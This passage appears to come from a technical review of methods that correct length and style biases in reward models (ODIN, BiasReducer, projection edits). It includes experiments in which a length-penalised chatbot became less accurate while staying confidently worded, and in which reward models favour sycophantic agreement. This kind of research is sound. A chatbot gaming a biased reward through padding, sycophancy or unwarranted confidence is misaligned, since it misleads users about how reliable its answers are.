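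### Two outputs, one of them discarded

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two scoring layers, or heads, on top of the same language model. During training the model adds their outputs:

score = content head + length head

The usual Bradley-Terry loss trains the sum of the length head's and content head's outputs to predict the annotators' choices. Further terms push the length head's output to correlate with response length and push the content head's correlation with length towards zero. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different features of the text. After training, developers discard the length head and use only the content head.

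The length head matters even though nobody uses its output later. Annotators' choices depend on length, so a model with only one head would have to either predict those choices less accurately or let length affect the score.

This method has the same weakness as subtracting a fitted length curve. If the longer explanations in the training data are usually more complete, the content head can reach zero correlation with length only by underweighting completeness. The method also requires a full training run.

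### Training pairs that separate length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee change the training data instead. They add pairs of responses with similar content but different lengths, so that length is no longer a clue to quality. They also add pairs with similar lengths but different content, where only content can explain which response is preferred. They report less length bias in the resulting reward model and more concise answers from a chatbot trained with it.

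In any method of this type, the labels on the equal-content pairs make a large difference. Suppose a reward model adds b points per token and the two versions differ by ΔL tokens. If half the labels favor the longer version and half the shorter, the average loss is

−½ log σ(b·ΔL) − ½ log σ(−b·ΔL)

This loss is smallest at b = 0, where it equals 0.69. At b·ΔL = 2 or −2 it is 1.13, so training moves b towards 0, where length has no effect on the reward. If every label favors the shorter version because padding counts as a fault, the loss becomes −log σ(−b·ΔL), which keeps falling as b becomes more negative. Only the rest of the training data then limits the penalty for length.

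Training a reward model on rewritten pairs has the same problems as rewriting experiments. If the longer version of a pair contains an extra fact, labeling the two versions as equal trains the model to ignore facts.

Several other methods are applied during training. CROME varies the attributes that should affect quality separately from those that should not, and Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tune reward models on counterfactual pairs. R-DPO and SimPO both train a chatbot directly on preferences; R-DPO adds a length penalty, and SimPO divides the reward by length. Ensembles of reward models and limits on extreme scores constrain the reward without targeting any particular feature.

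### Removing a direction from a finished model

*One Bias After Another* describes a correction that needs no retraining. It works on the hidden state h, the list of numbers that a reward model's last layer turns into a score. The researchers average the hidden states of verbose answers, subtract the average for concise answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p, and they remove the part of every hidden state that lies along it:

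h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h is the response's position along the direction, and α is the strength of the correction. Setting α = 1 removes the response's component along that direction completely. To correct several biases at once, the researchers make the directions perpendicular to each other and subtract the component along each one.

In most reward models the last step is linear, so the score is w·h plus a constant, where w is a list of weights. The effect on the score is then

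new score = old score − α(w·p)(p·h)

Suppose w·p is 0.5, a concise answer has position 1, and a verbose one has position 4. With α = 1, the concise answer loses 0.5 points and the verbose one loses 2.0, so the verbose answer drops by 1.5 points relative to the concise one. If w·p is negative, which means the model penalizes verbosity, the same formula raises the verbose answer relative to the concise one.

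### Correct answers that lose points for being long

*One Bias After Another* tests for length bias using school mathematics problems, whose solutions can be short or long and still correct. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 100 solutions to each problem. From these, the paper takes one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same language model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. If only correctness counted, a reward model would score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the rewrite.

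The table gives the percentage of problems on which it did so, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Verbose correct, before | Concise correct, after | Verbose correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
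| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The OpenAssistant model, released in 2023, does no better than guessing when the two solutions are about equally long. Its score of 83.7 per cent on verbose solutions therefore reflects a preference for long text rather than skill at mathematics, and this high score disappears when the length direction is removed.

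The four newer models err the other way, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long right one. AllenAI's model loses 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution is padded. The models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity and seem to have overcorrected, since even users who dislike padding would rarely want a wrong answer to score higher.

Part of the drop may be justified, because a small model wrote the padded solutions and may have muddled some of the steps. The recovery after the correction does not rule this out, since the researchers computed the length direction from the same type of padded solution.

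On the ordinary text in RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the newer models' scores rise with response length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (0.61 for the OpenAssistant model). This is compatible with the finding on padded solutions, because a longer response in ordinary data often contains more content, whereas padding adds length without content.

This can mislead group comparisons. A researcher who fits a length slope to ordinary responses will get a positive slope for such a model and subtract points from the wordier group. If that group's extra words are padding, the model's scores already include a penalty for them, and the adjustment adds another. A small padding test on the same reward model shows which way the correction should go.

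Removing the length direction reduced general accuracy slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent on RewardBench 2, averaged over the five models. The researchers count this as no worse than before because they allow a margin of five points. That margin is generous, since the top five models in the RewardBench 2 ranking lie about five points apart.

Each reward model also chose among 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but nearly all the gain came from the OpenAssistant model, which improved by 3.6 points. The other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

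Another test used 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. With Huang and colleagues' calibration it was 0.12, although that method had cut the correlation pooled over all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. For this test the researchers computed a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt, so the direction may represent thoroughness as well as length.

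### Choosing which features to edit

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, add a step that decides which features to correct for each new set of responses. They leave the hidden states alone and edit the weights of the last layer:

w′ = w − λ · [(w·C) / (C·C)] · C

C is the direction associated with one attribute and λ is the strength of the edit. When the last layer is linear, this edit is the same operation as the projection above, since setting p to C divided by its length and α to λ gives identical scores. The two methods differ in how they find the direction and how far they move along it.

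To find C, the researchers train a small auxiliary network on the differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses. The network compresses each difference into a shorter list of numbers, including one for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The researchers tie each number to its attribute using measures such as word count and, for every attribute except hedging, controlled rewrites. Another number captures changes common to all the rewrites, which addresses the problem of accidental polish. C is then the covariance between the hidden states of ordinary responses and the attribute's number.

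The researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than two percentage points. For a new dataset, they rank the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. This ranking requires the responses but not the human choices.

The researchers compared the edits with two types of further training. One, adapted from a method called RRM, used new pairs made from existing responses. The other used pairs rewritten to change a single attribute. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five reward models.

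| Test | Original | RRM-style pairs | Rewritten pairs | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5 | 56.7 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

With up to four edits, the gains are 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The further training helped less on average, and it lowered the accuracy of one reward model, InternLM2-7B, on Arena-StyleConflict. This comparison covers further training of finished models, so training a reward model on such pairs from the start might work better.

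The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is also the hardest to interpret. The benchmark consists of 1,000 pairs of answers in which the one that lost the human vote is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100 per cent. The hard comparisons in RM-Bench are similarly slanted, because the better answer always has the plainer style. The gains therefore show that the edits weaken a preference for elaborate answers, but a model edited until it penalized length would score even higher.

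By design, the edits sometimes go past λ = 1, the value at which the score no longer varies with the learned length signal. For one reward model, the method selected a length edit with λ = 1.5 on Arena-StyleConflict. The main guard against overcorrection is the two-point limit on ordinary preference data. A stricter test would add pairs in which voters chose the longer answer, in proportion to how often they do so.

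Liu and colleagues also trained two small chatbots using one of the reward models, both in its original form and with up to four edits. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, judged the chatbots' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Chatbot and reward | Words | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 274 | 53% | 6% | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 331 | 74% | 8% | 4.29 |
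| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 285 | 58% | 4% | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 301 | 66% | 6% | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 318 | 70% | 11% | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 291 | 55% | 3% | 4.01 |

With the edited reward, the answers were shorter and less often wordy, and their judged quality did not fall. The differences in sycophancy were only four and eight answers. Claude Sonnet 5 also labeled unsupported confidence, but the published tables omit those labels. That is unfortunate, because confidence is what changed when other researchers penalized length.

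### A length penalty that changed more than length

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when a developer corrects for length and then trains on the result. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the last model in the mathematics table, as the reward model. From each score they subtracted a price for length:

adjusted reward = reward score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

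With λ = 4, every 100 tokens lowers the score by four points. The chatbot was trained with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value, for a total of twelve runs of 600 steps each. The training method, group relative policy optimization, generates several answers to each prompt (here four) and makes the chatbot more likely to give those that score above the group's average. The penalty β on drifting from the original chatbot was 0.02 in every run.

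| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, open-ended (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

As intended, the penalty shortened responses, by 17 per cent between λ = 0 and λ = 8. Nothing changed on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended trivia questions, accuracy fell from 56 to 41 per cent while the chatbot's stated confidence rose slightly, so the calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) grew. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the original chatbot on all the accuracy and confidence measures, so the penalty caused the change, not the training itself.

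Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one bias shifts the effect of training onto another feature. Confidence is plausibly that feature because caveats add tokens and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. In *One Bias After Another*, this same reward model picked the correct answer 27 percentage points less often when that answer opened with an expression of doubt. A chatbot that drops its caveats therefore gets both a smaller length penalty and a higher score from the reward model.

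The evidence for the loss of accuracy is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the increase in overconfidence comes from the 15-point fall in accuracy. It is not obvious why a shift towards confident wording would make a chatbot's answers less accurate. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 29 to 52 per cent for accuracy at λ = 8. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance with four seeds. The study covered only one chatbot, trained on one reward model.

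A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Answers endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for model and prompt. In the training runs, though, the chatbot did not become significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user questioned it.

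### Four chatbots and one test set

Researchers usually test reward models on a fixed set of responses, such as RM-Bench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can guarantee that a correction has removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

The proof uses responses with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. People value only quality, but the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three features are unrelated. Four developers then use the same reward model and correction to train four chatbots, which differ only in what their long answers are like before training.

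Training on a feature also changes whatever accompanies that feature in the chatbot's own answers. When the correction takes length out of the reward, each other feature therefore shifts by

change = −(covariance of the feature with length in the starting chatbot's answers) / β

The four cases below use β = 1. Each change is the difference between a chatbot trained on the corrected reward and the same chatbot trained on the uncorrected one.

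| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length improves a chatbot if its long answers are its bad ones, and makes it worse if they are its good ones. The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four rows, so every score computed from them is the same too and can't show which effect the correction will have. Even a test set that listed the true quality of each response would not show this, because the effect depends on the chatbot's own answers.

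The meaning of "substitution" here is broader than in everyday use. It includes any shift in another feature that should not matter, provided that quality does not improve. The shift can be in either direction. Confidence falls in the third row, whereas it rose in the training experiment. Changing the covariance in that row from 0.5 to −0.5 would make confidence rise, and the proof would still hold.

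Fixed tests still have some value despite this result. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying accuracy, in which accuracy on a fixed test correlated with how well the reward performed in use. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A better test score therefore gives some reason to expect better training results, but does not guarantee them. The proof also has an exception when the test responses come from the same chatbot that developers will train. They can then reweight those responses to predict what training will do, although the prediction becomes unreliable once training favors answers that the chatbot rarely gave before.

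### Evidence that can tell the outcomes apart

A developer can distinguish the four results by using the reward model as intended, in a short training run or best-of-N sampling, and comparing the answers produced with and without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting with at least two chatbots from different families and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together with a measure of true quality. They also ask developers to report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, since the scale of the reward affects training.

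If quality falls and no other feature changes, the developer can repeat the run with weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction itself is removing something useful.

Lamparth and colleagues looked for such evidence in 30 published works on correcting this type of bias and found that none reported all of it. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues re-ran the methods. Another twelve tested the resulting answers and reported an improvement, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the resulting answers.

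Many of these methods may still have worked, since the survey shows only that their published results don't rule out failure. BiasReducer comes fairly close to the recommended standard. It uses two chatbots from different families and reports quality, wordiness and sycophancy after training, but not confidence or the spread of the scores. Even complete reporting would cover only the listed features, and a bias could still shift to one that nobody measured.

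### Comparing groups without training anything

A researcher who only wants to compare the average scores of two fixed groups of responses trains no chatbot, so nothing can shift as confidence did in the training experiment. But a smaller version of the problem remains. Lamparth and colleagues show that, on the data used for the fit, subtracting a fitted length term does not change the reward model's estimated reliance on any other measured feature. If group A is also more confident or more emotional than group B, the part of the score gap due to that difference remains, and a reader may mistake it for a preference about content.

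With a projection, the opposite error can occur as well, because the direction may carry some of the trait under study. The formula for the edited score shows how much the gap between the groups shrinks:

reduction in gap = α(w·p) × (A's average position along p − B's average position along p)

Suppose that α is 1, w·p is 0.5, and the average position is 3.0 for group A and 2.0 for the other group. The edit then removes 0.5 points from the reward gap. The researcher can check whether length accounts for all of it by comparing pairs of responses with the same prompt and token count. If A's position is still 0.4 higher in those pairs, about 0.2 of the 0.5 points came from something other than length, possibly the opinion or authorship that the study is about.

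Because the altered model is a different model, only the original scores can show whether a reward model already in use favors one group. The edited version only helps to explain those scores. Even if the edit removes the gap between the two groups' scores, a chatbot trained on the edited model might still treat the groups differently. To find out, a researcher would have to train one, or at least run best-of-N sampling with the edited model and examine the answers it selects.

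### Sentiment intensity

None of the methods described here targets sentiment intensity. ODIN and the pairs of Kim, Oh and Lee deal with length. *One Bias After Another* reports directions for length, expressions of uncertainty, stated confidence and the position of an answer in a list, and an unsuccessful attempt at one for sycophancy. The closest attribute to sentiment intensity in BiasReducer is the use of emojis and exclamation marks, which captures some gushing but misses sentences such as "I am so deeply sorry for your loss". JudgeBiasBench has a set of pairs about sentiment, but Liu and colleagues report only an average over that set and six others, so their results do not show whether the edits reduced any effect of sentiment.

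The projection method could be extended to it. A researcher would write three versions of each response with the same claims and the same number of tokens: one neutral, one intensely positive and one intensely negative. The direction for intensity would be

(average h of positive versions + average h of negative versions) / 2 − average h of neutral versions

scaled to length one. Using both signs keeps the strength of a feeling separate from its pleasantness.

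The attempt to remove sycophancy suggests that this may be difficult. The researchers computed a direction for agreeing with an answer the user suggests, and removed it. In one Skywork model, on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, this cut the rate of accepting wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, the rate of accepting correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. The model's internal state did not separate harmful agreement from useful agreement. Warmth may behave similarly, since its value also depends on the prompt. A test of any such edit would therefore need some prompts that call for warmth and some that do not, as judged by people.
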